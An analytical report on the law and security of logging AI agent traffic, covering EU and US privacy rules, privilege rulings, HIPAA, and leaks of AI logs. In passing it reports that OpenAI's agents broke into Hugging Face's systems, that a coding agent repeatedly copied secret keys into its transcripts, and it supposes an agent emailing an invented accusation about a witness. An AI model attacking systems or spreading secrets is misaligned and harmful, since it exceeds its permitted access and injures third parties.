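These rules probably don't cover most AI providers when they run a model. The rules apply to services that let people communicate with each other, and a lawyer who prompts a model isn't writing to a person. The email company that delivered the medical letter is covered, so if one company runs both the mailbox and the agent, the letter may have stronger protection in the mailbox than after the agent has copied it into a prompt. The witness and her doctor would have no reason to expect this difference.

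Article 5(3) of the Directive applies more widely. It requires any company to get consent before reading information stored on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The agent has to read the email thread to write the summary the lawyer asked for. But if the provider later collected old transcripts from the lawyer's laptop for its own safety research, it would probably need consent.

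### Do the rulings against mass data retention apply to private logs?

In 2006 the EU required phone and internet companies to keep metadata about everyone's communications for six months to two years, so the police could use it. The Court of Justice struck down that law in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court ruled that member states couldn't impose general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime either.

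The Court also rejected shorter retention periods in *SpaceNet* (2022), where Germany required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other metadata for ten weeks. It accepted some exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), including general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security, retention targeted at particular groups or places, and orders to preserve specific data quickly.

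An AI provider that keeps every customer's prompts for 30 days stores content, not just metadata, for slightly longer than Germany's four weeks. But the rulings don't make such a log unlawful, because they concern laws that force companies to store data for the authorities, whereas the provider chose to store it for its own purposes. Customers, unlike the witness, can also move to another provider.

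The reasoning still applies indirectly to private companies, because judges interpret the GDPR's necessity test in light of the same fundamental rights. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* rulings, the Court held that private credit agencies couldn't keep records of people's release from debt longer than the public insolvency register did. The register kept them for six months and the agencies for three years. A provider should therefore expect a court to ask why it stores data about people nobody suspects.

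The retention rulings would apply directly if a government ordered all AI providers to store prompts. They would apply even if the providers didn't count as communications companies, because *La Quadrature du Net* applied similar limits to hosting companies through the GDPR. Such an order would probably be harder to defend than the 2006 law, which the Court struck down even though it noted that the law didn't cover the content of communications.

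### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act seems to do the opposite, because it requires some companies to keep logs for "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The Act doesn't define "lifetime" in years, according to the software vendor Flux Point Studios, but two other articles set minimum storage periods for the logs. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, which may not be the company that runs the model. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

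None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (*Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*) and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The official reasons for postponing them, given in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), include delays to the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

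The law firm's agent probably won't be high-risk even then. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but this agent summarises emails for a private firm. A company's inspection software could be high-risk, however, if it rates employees by how they use their agents, because the list also includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The employer would then have to inform the workers and their representatives before using it.

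For high-risk systems, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs conflicts less with the GDPR than it first appears to. Articles 19 and 26 both let data-protection law make exceptions to the minimum. Article 12 requires a record of events but doesn't explicitly require every log to contain complete prompts and outputs. It specifically requires input data only for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and then only for searches that led to a match.

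A deployer could therefore keep an event log for six months, showing which tools an agent called and when, and delete the content much sooner. The log alone might not be enough to explain why an agent made a harmful decision, and the Act doesn't settle how much detail a deployer must record for that purpose. The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the Act and the GDPR interact. In June 2026 the IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft could appear soon and a final version by the end of the year.

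## What do US interception law and professional secrecy allow?

In the United States, a company's right to read an agent's traffic depends more on who sent it, who received it and who agreed to the reading than on whom it describes. Interception law protects the people communicating. Lawyers and health-care providers also have duties of secrecy, which affect the AI companies they hire. Suppose the law firm, its client and the witness are all in California, which has one of the country's strictest consent rules.

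### The federal ban on interception

The Wiretap Act makes it a federal crime to use a machine to capture other people's communications without court approval, unless an exception applies. Offenders face up to five years in prison, fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, and civil claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *Privacy*. The ban also covers getting someone else to intercept the communications, so a company can't avoid it by hiring a vendor.

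The most important exception is consent. A party to a communication may record it, and an outsider may do so if one party has agreed beforehand. When the law firm's agent sends a prompt, the AI provider is the receiving party, so it can read the prompt without intercepting anything. The exception also covers the firm's gateway if the lawyers have accepted a clear policy that it records their agents' traffic.

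Another exception lets a communications service intercept messages in the normal course of business when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. An AI provider that counted as such a service could use this exception to look for attacks on its own systems, but the exception is a weaker basis for finding customers who plan to attack strangers. The provider will seldom need it, since it is usually a party to the prompts.

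### What happens once the message is stored

Courts generally consider a message intercepted only if it is captured in transit. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers messages in storage. It bans breaking into a communications service to get at them, but not access that the service itself has authorised. A provider can therefore search its own logs without violating that ban.

The Act is stricter about disclosure. In general, a service open to the public may not give the contents of its users' messages to anyone else. It may do so if the sender or recipient consents, if disclosure is necessary to protect the service's rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators normally need a warrant to demand the contents.

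Congress wrote these rules for email and rented computing, and they fit AI services awkwardly. When a company processes data for a customer, the protection applies only if the customer hasn't authorised the company to read the data to provide some other service. A contract that let a provider search prompts to sell advertising might therefore remove the protection, but it is less clear whether one that allowed safety reviews would. The limits on disclosure don't apply to the law firm's gateway, because the firm doesn't offer it to the public.

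### Is the AI company a tool or an eavesdropper?

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) goes further than federal law. Section 632 requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, and section 631 forbids outsiders to read a message in transit without the consent of all parties. People can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, according to Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). A voice agent that unlawfully handled 1,000 calls could therefore cost its maker $5 million.

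Section 631 doesn't apply to the parties to a conversation, so many lawsuits depend on whether an AI vendor is merely one party's tool. In the leading case, *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs had phoned businesses that used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. Its virtual agent could answer a call, and if a human employee took over, the software transcribed the conversation and suggested replies. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but let the plaintiffs amend it, and refused to dismiss the amended version in February 2025.

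ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains the two tests the judge had to choose between. Under the extension test, a vendor is an outsider only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while under the capability test it is enough that the vendor could do so. The judge chose the capability test because another clause of section 631 already covers the use of intercepted information, so it made no sense to read a use requirement into the rest of the section.

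Google's terms allowed it to use call data if the business customer gave permission, and the judge found this enough to suggest that Google had the capability. Google argued that its contracts otherwise forbade such use and that it hadn't trained its AI on the calls, but neither argument succeeded. In August 2025 another judge in the same federal district, Susan Illston, adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. The plaintiff had ordered a Domino's pizza by phone and alleged that an AI company's servers had received her name, address and card details.

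Almost any vendor that handles plain text could use it for something, so under the capability test, promising not to use it doesn't help the vendor. The promise does help under the extension test, but a caller has to allege misuse before seeing any evidence of what the vendor did. Neither test fits safety inspection well. If a court decided that a provider's misuse checks served the provider's own purposes, the provider would be an outsider even under the extension test.

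These rulings decided only that the plaintiffs had described a possible violation. They don't bind other judges, and earlier decisions in the same district had applied the extension test. Defendants in federal court can also argue that the plaintiff has suffered no concrete harm and so lacks standing to sue. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that this argument could end the capability test, because in *Popa*, a case about software that records visits to websites, an appeals court found no standing where the software hadn't collected embarrassing or otherwise private information.

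The standing defence has worked at least once against a claim about an AI assistant. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that in July 2026 a court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini assistant reading Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, and they could have switched the features off. They have since amended their complaint. The defence would be weaker against someone like the pizza customer, who could point to a card number and had no way to switch the feature off.

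Plaintiffs are also adapting their lawsuits. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant sued in state court, where standing rules can be looser. To argue that SoundHound is more than the restaurant's tool, she cites its privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services.

*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a meeting assistant that captures sound from the user's computer without appearing as a participant in the call. The plaintiff also brings a claim under the federal Wiretap Act, even though the user had consented. One party's consent doesn't count under the Act if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and the plaintiff argues that violating CIPA was such a wrong. This argument looks circular if the violation is the recording itself. A claim based on what Granola later did with the recording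 would be stronger.

California's legislature may settle some of this. In 2026 it was considering a measure to reduce the large number of wiretap suits, according to Law360's *Data Privacy & AI Issues To Watch For The Rest Of 2026* (2026).

### When an agent writes to someone who never agreed

Suppose the law firm's agent emails the witness to ask when her treatment ended, and she replies. The firm is a party to the exchange, so federal law lets it store her reply and share it with its AI provider. Storing the reply probably doesn't violate California's section 632 either. Courts have often held that people who write online can't expect the conversation to go unrecorded, since the recipient automatically gets a copy.

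The provider's position is less certain. It could argue that the email had already arrived when the agent's runtime fetched it, so the provider read only a new message from the firm. *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a case about Meta's tracking software on a clinic's website, gives this argument some support. A federal judge ruled that Meta didn't read the data in transit by filtering them after they arrived. But section 631 also covers messages as they are "received at any place within this state", and an agent may pass on a reply within seconds, before any lawyer has seen it.

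A phone call is riskier. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the *Ambriz* plaintiffs overcame Google's objection about timing because they alleged that Google learned what callers said before the business did, or at the same moment. A voice agent can hardly avoid doing the same, because it has to process speech as it arrives.

The agent could ask for consent in its first message. The request should name the AI provider and explain what it does with the text, because the Chipotle caller argues that a warning that her call "will be recorded" did not disclose an outside AI company. The witness also needs another way to answer, such as a lawyer's phone number, or she has little choice. The firm can't escape the rule by working from another state. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to a brokerage whose Georgia office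 had recorded calls with clients in California. An agent that contacts strangers often can't tell where they are, so it is safest to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

Consent clauses work well between companies, and reasonably well for employees who have read a clear policy. They can't provide consent for someone who hasn't agreed to them when California law requires that person's consent. Granola lets customers opt out of having their meetings used to improve its models, but other participants can't opt out if they have no account.

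Even California's rule doesn't help the witness whose medical letter the client forwarded to the firm, because only the client and the firm were parties to that message. Unlike the GDPR, interception law generally doesn't protect the people a message describes.

### What a lawyer must find out before using an agent

Lawyers have a broader duty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, a lawyer must keep secret all information relating to a client's case, whatever its source. The duty therefore covers the witness's letter, though it is the client who can consent to its disclosure.

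The association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies this duty to generative AI. Before entering client information into such a tool, a lawyer must assess how likely people inside or outside the firm are to see it. The opinion advises lawyers to read a service's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has, to learn who can access the data.

A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before using a tool that learns from what users enter. General wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information it will receive, and how others might use that information against the client. This standard is much higher than the one for most software contracts, which users can accept with a click.

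The opinion warns that such a tool can expose one client's secrets to people working on another client's case, even within a single firm. The law firm's agent created a similar problem when its search put extracts from other clients' cases into the third request. The injury client can't consent for those clients. To rely on consent, a firm would have to get it from every client whose files the agent can search, or limit each search to one case.

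A 30-day safety log falls between the opinion's categories, because the provider keeps the text without necessarily training on it. The lawyer still has a general duty to take reasonable precautions and so should find out whether the provider's employees can open the log, and why. The opinion isn't binding, but state regulators and courts often look to the association's opinions when they interpret their own rules.

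### Does the provider's right to read destroy privilege?

Attorney-client privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality. It lets a client refuse to give an opponent or prosecutor confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to get legal advice. A related rule protects work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026 several courts had to decide whether these protections still apply when a person uses an AI service.

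In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff allowed prosecutors to read about 31 documents that the FBI had seized from the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. The documents were reports on his possible defences, which he had Claude prepare after he received a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not instructed him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them.

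Rakoff denied attorney-client privilege because Claude isn't a lawyer, the exchanges weren't confidential, and Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice from it. His finding on confidentiality relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, under which the company collected prompts and outputs, trained on them and could disclose them to others, including regulators. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it.

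Prosecutors had taken the documents from Heppner's home, so Anthropic's right to read and share his exchanges counted against him even though it hadn't handed anything over. A notice that helps a provider prove consent under the Wiretap Act can therefore weaken a user's claim to privilege. But Rakoff held that the first reason was enough by itself, so the case might have ended the same way under a stricter privacy policy.

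Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that its logic would deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. That would be harsh on a client who needs a translation to understand a lawyer's letter. The claim to privilege is stronger for the law firm's translation agent, because a lawyer chose to use it. Rakoff accepted that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as a lawyer's agent, much as an outside expert can, but he did not decide the point. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the case also left open what happens when lawyers use AI themselves or choose a service with a different privacy policy.

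Other courts have been more protective, mainly of work product. The table draws on the law firm Crowell's list of rulings (2026). For the two June decisions, it also draws on accounts by the law firm Jones Walker and by Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026), in *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

| Case and date (2026) | Who used the AI service | Decision |
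|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff with no lawyer | Work product; using ChatGPT didn't waive protection |
| *Heppner*, New York, 17 February | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | Neither privileged nor work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff with no lawyer | Protection can apply, but the plaintiff must name the tool |
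| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas, 3 June | A company's principal, not a lawyer | Work product, but the company must disclose which discovery materials it gave the tool |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, 4 June | A party to a civil case | Court blocked a demand for the whole ChatGPT account |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, Florida, 21 October | A defendant in a civil case | No blanket protection; the defendant must justify it document by document |

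Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Sharing a privileged conversation with almost any outsider can end the privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to, and an AI company isn't the opponent. The judge in *Warner* didn't consider attorney-client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

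The judges also disagree. In *Heppner*, Rakoff thought that work product had to be prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. The Texas judge expressly disagreed, citing the wording of that state's rules. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell rejected the idea that people lose all privacy when a company stores their data, since nearly every email passes through such a company. Her view better fits how people live now. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a standard clause in a privacy policy could decide whether a conversation is confidential, even if nobody at the company ever opens it.

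Dominguez Braswell still saw a danger in AI services and set conditions for giving them the other side's confidential documents. The provider's contract must forbid it to store or use the documents to train or improve its model. The contract must also forbid disclosure to outsiders, except where the service can't work without it, and let the user delete the documents on request. The plaintiff had proposed banning services whose terms allow internal human review, but the judge's conditions don't include that ban. A provider could therefore read some of the material for safety and still comply. A mandatory 30-day log would be harder to reconcile with deletion on request. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the conditions would rule out most cheap AI services and disadvantage people without lawyers.

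These rulings support the advice for law firms in the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Before You Prompt*. *Before You Prompt* recommends using business AI services whose contracts bar training on user data and allow its deletion, getting the client's informed consent, and keeping a written record that a lawyer directed the AI's use. The last step would have given Heppner a better argument, though it might still have failed.

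### Contracts for patient records

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient records for them. Before a hospital sends such records to an AI provider, the two must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement must specify how the provider may use the records and require the provider to protect them, report breaches, and hold its subcontractors to the same limits. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the records if feasible.

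Zero data retention reduces what a thief could steal, but a provider still needs this agreement because it receives and processes the records. The US health department says that even a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key needs one.

HIPAA lets the provider's employees read patient records only for purposes the agreement allows, and they should generally see no more than the purpose requires. The agreement may let the provider use records for its own "proper management and administration", which would probably cover checking for attacks on its servers. That wording less clearly covers reading a hospital's prompts to see whether one of its employees was planning to attack somebody else. A careful hospital would have the agreement explicitly permit such reviews or rule them out.

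The law sets no maximum retention period for the provider's copy either, so a 30-day safety log can be lawful if the agreement allows it. But a hospital can't assume that its existing agreement covers every model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the company's 30-day rule for its most capable models, tells customers with these agreements to check which configurations may use those models. Retention also makes a breach more serious, because the hospital may have to notify every patient whose records were in the log.

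The patient doesn't sign the business associate agreement, and HIPAA often lets a hospital share records with a contractor without asking the patient. The agreement is similar in this way to the law firm's contract with its provider, but HIPAA sets many of its terms, and the government can penalise the contractor directly for violating important parts of the law.

HIPAA probably doesn't protect the copy of the witness's letter in the agent's traffic. It applied to the doctor who wrote the letter, but not to the client who forwarded it or to a firm that represents an injured person. If the firm instead represented the doctor's hospital and received the letter for that work, HIPAA would require it to have an agreement with the hospital, and another with its AI provider before the agent could read the letter.

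## Do monitoring records become a security liability?

A company may regret keeping a log even if it had the legal right to do so. Thieves can steal the log, and outsiders can also get it through an employee, a court order or a bankruptcy sale. The damage depends on what the agents wrote in the log and how many sessions it holds when outsiders get it.

### What agents write into their own logs

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined every transcript that the coding agent Copilot had left on Khan's workstation between April and October 2026. The 45 sessions were all real work and contained 102,233 records. Khan and Kumar K S searched these for strings that look like credentials, such as access keys in the formats that GitHub and Amazon use, the first line of a private key, or a password next to its label. They found such strings in 1,326 records across 16 sessions.

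A person had typed only 44 of those records. Another 654 were the agent's own messages, and 628 were instructions it had sent to tools, so the agent had written about 97% of them. The 208 most reliable matches involved five different keys, so each appeared about 40 times on average. Asking staff not to paste passwords into prompts would help, but an agent that has come across a key once may copy it into the log many times.

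Some of the 1,326 records may be false matches, since the text after the word "password" can be a placeholder. The figures also come from one developer using one product. Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot and expect other teams' rates to differ.

They also built Soei, a tool that condenses transcripts into a record and filters them before storing anything. It keeps only approved types of information, so prompts, messages, command text and tool output never enter the record. The design also replaces any remaining credential with a placeholder and turns file names into codes. The record was a fifth of the transcripts' size and contained no matches for the credential patterns. It could still show which edits had failed and whether the agent had run any check after its last edit.

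The absence of matches doesn't show how well a filter would clean a log that keeps conversations, because Soei left out nearly all the text. The original transcripts also stayed on the workstation with the keys still in them, and a cleaner second record reduces the risk only if somebody deletes the originals.

Stolen credentials are also easier to deal with than a leak of the witness's medical history, because a company can replace a key in minutes but she has no way to make her history private again.

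Some logs contain keys that still work. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) found that CoralOS, a server program that coordinates agents, wrote working session secrets to its logs by default. Anyone who could read those logs could get into a live session, and companies often let many more people read their logs than control their agents.

### How AI logs have leaked

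In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). One table held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats and DeepSeek's access keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

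The table's columns included times, service names and the source of each request, which suggests that engineers used it to monitor how the service was running. DeepSeek had apparently put the content of conversations into its telemetry, which OpenTelemetry's standard advises against by default. Without that content, the open database would still have been a serious mistake, but it would have exposed far less about users.

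OpenAI had a milder case in November 2025. An outside company, Mixpanel, measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. According to Jungco's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (2025), an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message and exported a set of customer data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers among the data that may have leaked. The attacker didn't get chats, prompts, passwords or access keys.

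Mixpanel noticed the attack on 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. It warned users that the stolen details could make a fake email from OpenAI more convincing. That is a real danger, but a much smaller one than having their prompts published. Mixpanel had more than 11,000 corporate customers, so one breach at such a supplier could affect many companies' users.

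A much larger exposure came to light in October 2026. Cybernews researchers found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that offers access to many companies' AI models. It held 17.6 million files (22.7 terabytes), including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, adds that the files included business documents.

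The files also included support logs about sex dolls. A customer who writes to a shop about such a purchase has probably never heard of 302.ai, and is in much the same position as the witness. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal opened the files, but that doesn't rule it out.

### A test with two million fake secrets

Researchers found the DeepSeek and 302.ai exposures by chance. The security company Dragos searched for thefts that nobody had noticed. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company planted canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when used, in two million AI prompts. Some were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt and had no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

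A Dragos test that ran from July to November 2026 found attackers stealing data from three companies that host AI models, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October, including requests the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, so a shorter retention period probably wouldn't have protected the data. In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention setting.

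Dragos also found people who collected prompts without breaking in. Sellers on an open marketplace for AI services offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and kept what customers sent. A person in France took the passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server as its administrator.

The most direct evidence of a broken retention promise involved a Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name. The lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the rest must have come from a stored copy.

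OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 of its endpoints. This response makes the findings more credible, although Dragos sells security products and benefits from the publicity. Neither company has named the providers, so outsiders can't check the details or confirm that OpenRouter removed the same three that attackers had entered.

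### Employees who may read the logs

Some people who read private prompts have permission. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported in September that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, which could include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. The report drew on leaked internal documents and on real prompts that the news site 404 Media had seen, so the review had already let some users' words reach journalists.

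This review was meant to improve the product, not to catch attackers, but a safety team's access creates the same weakness. Encryption and passwords don't stop an authorised reader from copying a conversation. Suppose each of 200 reviewers has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With 20 reviewers, it falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should limit how many people can open conversations as well as how long it keeps them.

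### When a court wants the logs

A lawsuit can stop a company from deleting its logs and later force it to hand them over, as *The New York Times v. OpenAI* did. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and it wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the service reproduced the articles.

OpenAI normally deleted a chat within 30 days after the user erased it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved. The order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored no logs for them.

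The next dispute was about who could read the chats. The newspaper and other publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search it first and produce only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He noted that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are secretly recorded. He also considered users adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's limits on who could see the chats.

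That reasoning is fair to a user who typed in a question, but it doesn't fit someone like the witness, who never gave OpenAI any information. If a user had pasted her letter into ChatGPT, removing her name might not have hidden her identity from a reader who knew about the accident. She would also have had little chance to object, since Wang refused to let even a ChatGPT user join the case to argue for users' privacy.

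Litigation exposes chats in a much more controlled way than an open database does. A judge decides what each side may see, and lawyers can be punished for misusing it. The chats may also be the only way to prove a legitimate claim. But the case shows that a court can extend a company's normal 30-day retention period for chats without asking the people who appear in them.

### When the company is for sale

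People use Character.AI's chatbots as companions, so their chats can be as intimate as a diary. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors.

A bankrupt company usually has to raise money for its creditors, and its users' data may be among its most valuable assets. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

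A company that adult users didn't choose would then hold their old conversations. This may change little if the buyer honours the same privacy policy, and many users would probably rather keep their chat history than lose it. But the buyer may have different plans for the data, and a user who told a chatbot about a suicidal friend can't ask for the friend's consent.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information can't sell that information unless a court approves, after the appointment of an ombudsman who can advise on privacy. This protection is easy to avoid, because a policy can explicitly allow a transfer when the business changes hands, and many do. The protection also mainly covers names, contact details and similar information that people supply when they buy something for personal or household use.

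The law firm's prompts wouldn't fit the rule well because the firm buys its AI service for business, so it would have to rely on its contract. If the provider went bankrupt and broke a promise of confidentiality, the firm might have to claim compensation alongside the other creditors. A shorter retention period would protect the firm more reliably than the contract, because the provider can't sell a log it has already deleted.

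### How many sessions are exposed at once?

These routes all lead to whatever the company has stored. For a steady flow of work, the amount is simple to calculate:

sessions stored = sessions per day × share kept × days kept

Suppose a company's agents handle 50,000 sessions a day. If the company logs every session and keeps the records for 30 days, a thief who copies the log gets 1,500,000 sessions. Keeping the records for only seven days reduces this to 350,000, and keeping a random 2% of sessions for 30 days reduces it to 30,000.

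The table also shows how many sessions would contain apparent credentials at the rate in the Soei study, 16 in 45. That rate comes from one developer, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. The last two columns show the chance that an investigator finds complete records of an attack spread over two sessions, such as the two innocent-looking questions that OpenAI's Aleah Houze described. Both sessions took place on the same day, and the investigator starts looking either five or 20 days later.

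| What the company keeps | Sessions stored | With apparent credentials | Both sessions found after 5 days | Both found after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 1,500,000 | 533,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Everything for 7 days | 350,000 | 124,000 | 100% | 0% |
| A 2% sample for 30 days | 30,000 | 11,000 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The sample cuts the stored records by 98% but is almost useless for this investigation, because the chance of keeping both sessions is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. The company could improve the odds to one in 50 by sampling accounts instead of sessions, since it would then keep everything from the chosen accounts. On average, it would store no more than before.

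A random sample is better for finding common faults. If an agent mishandles one session in 1,000, the sample will contain about 30 examples, enough to see what is going wrong. If only ten sessions in a million are harmful, the sample will contain an average of 0.3 harmful sessions, so the company will usually find none.

A court order that stops deletion can change all these figures. A company with 50,000 sessions a day and 30-day retention would have had 1.5 million sessions in storage when an order like Wang's arrived on 13 May, and 8.3 million by 26 September, 136 days later.

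The formula measures what a thief can copy in one quick visit. As with wiretap systems, retention matters much less if an intruder stays and copies requests as they arrive. Shorter retention therefore protects well when a database is left open, as DeepSeek's was, but poorly against the largest theft that Dragos found.

### What a missing log costs

The best argument for keeping logs is that without them a company may never discover a breach, and the victims may be unable to prove what happened to them. Khan and Kumar K S point out that nobody can reconstruct a history for an audit if the system didn't record it at the time. The Greek phone-tapping investigation ran into this problem because Vodafone's switches kept transaction logs for only five days.

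Detailed records can help the victim of an attack work out which systems to repair and whom to warn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Without such records, a victim may have to either warn everyone or warn nobody.

Deleting records can protect the witness before a leak, but it can also protect the company that causes one. If her diagnosis appears online, she will want to know whether the law firm, its AI provider or the translation company leaked it. If all three have deleted their records, each can blame the others, and she may be unable to prove a claim against any of them.

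However, as Chan suggested, a record of actions is often enough to trace a leak, without copies of conversations. The firm already has the original letter in its case files, so a log doesn't need to contain another copy. Access records can also provide evidence of who opened the files, instead of a vague assurance that nobody has confirmed a theft. These records can attract spies too, as the Salt Typhoon hackers' theft of call records showed, but they reveal much less than the full text.

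The Dragos test further weakens the argument for keeping content because it detected the thefts without a copy of any real customer's conversation. Dragos recorded which fake secret it had put in which prompt and watched the empty accounts for visitors. The law firm could similarly plant a fake key in its own agent's traffic, but this method won't detect a thief who reads the medical letter and ignores the key.

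Some questions do need the content. METR could explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only because it had their messages and reasoning. If an agent invents an accusation about the witness and emails it to an insurer, the log may hold the firm's only copy of the text. A log without the text would show that the agent sent an email, but the witness couldn't use it to prove what the email said about her.

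The case for keeping records of actions for months is therefore strong. The case for keeping everyone's conversations for 30 days is weaker, since that exposes more than four times as many sessions as keeping them for seven. The extra 23 days help only with problems that are discovered after the first week and can't be resolved from the record of actions. A company could count such cases. KBY Technologies' account of three providers unaware of their own breaches suggests that late discoveries happen.

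One compromise is to keep all conversations for seven days and only the flagged ones for a year, with redaction where it works. If detectors flag 0.1% of the 50,000 daily sessions, the company stores 350,000 recent sessions and 17,900 older flagged ones. That is about a quarter of what 30-day retention would store, and the company keeps evidence about flagged sessions for much longer. The compromise fails when no detector flags an attack and nobody notices it within a week. The company would then know which tools the agent had called, but not what it had written.

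## Can agent traffic be checked without people reading it?

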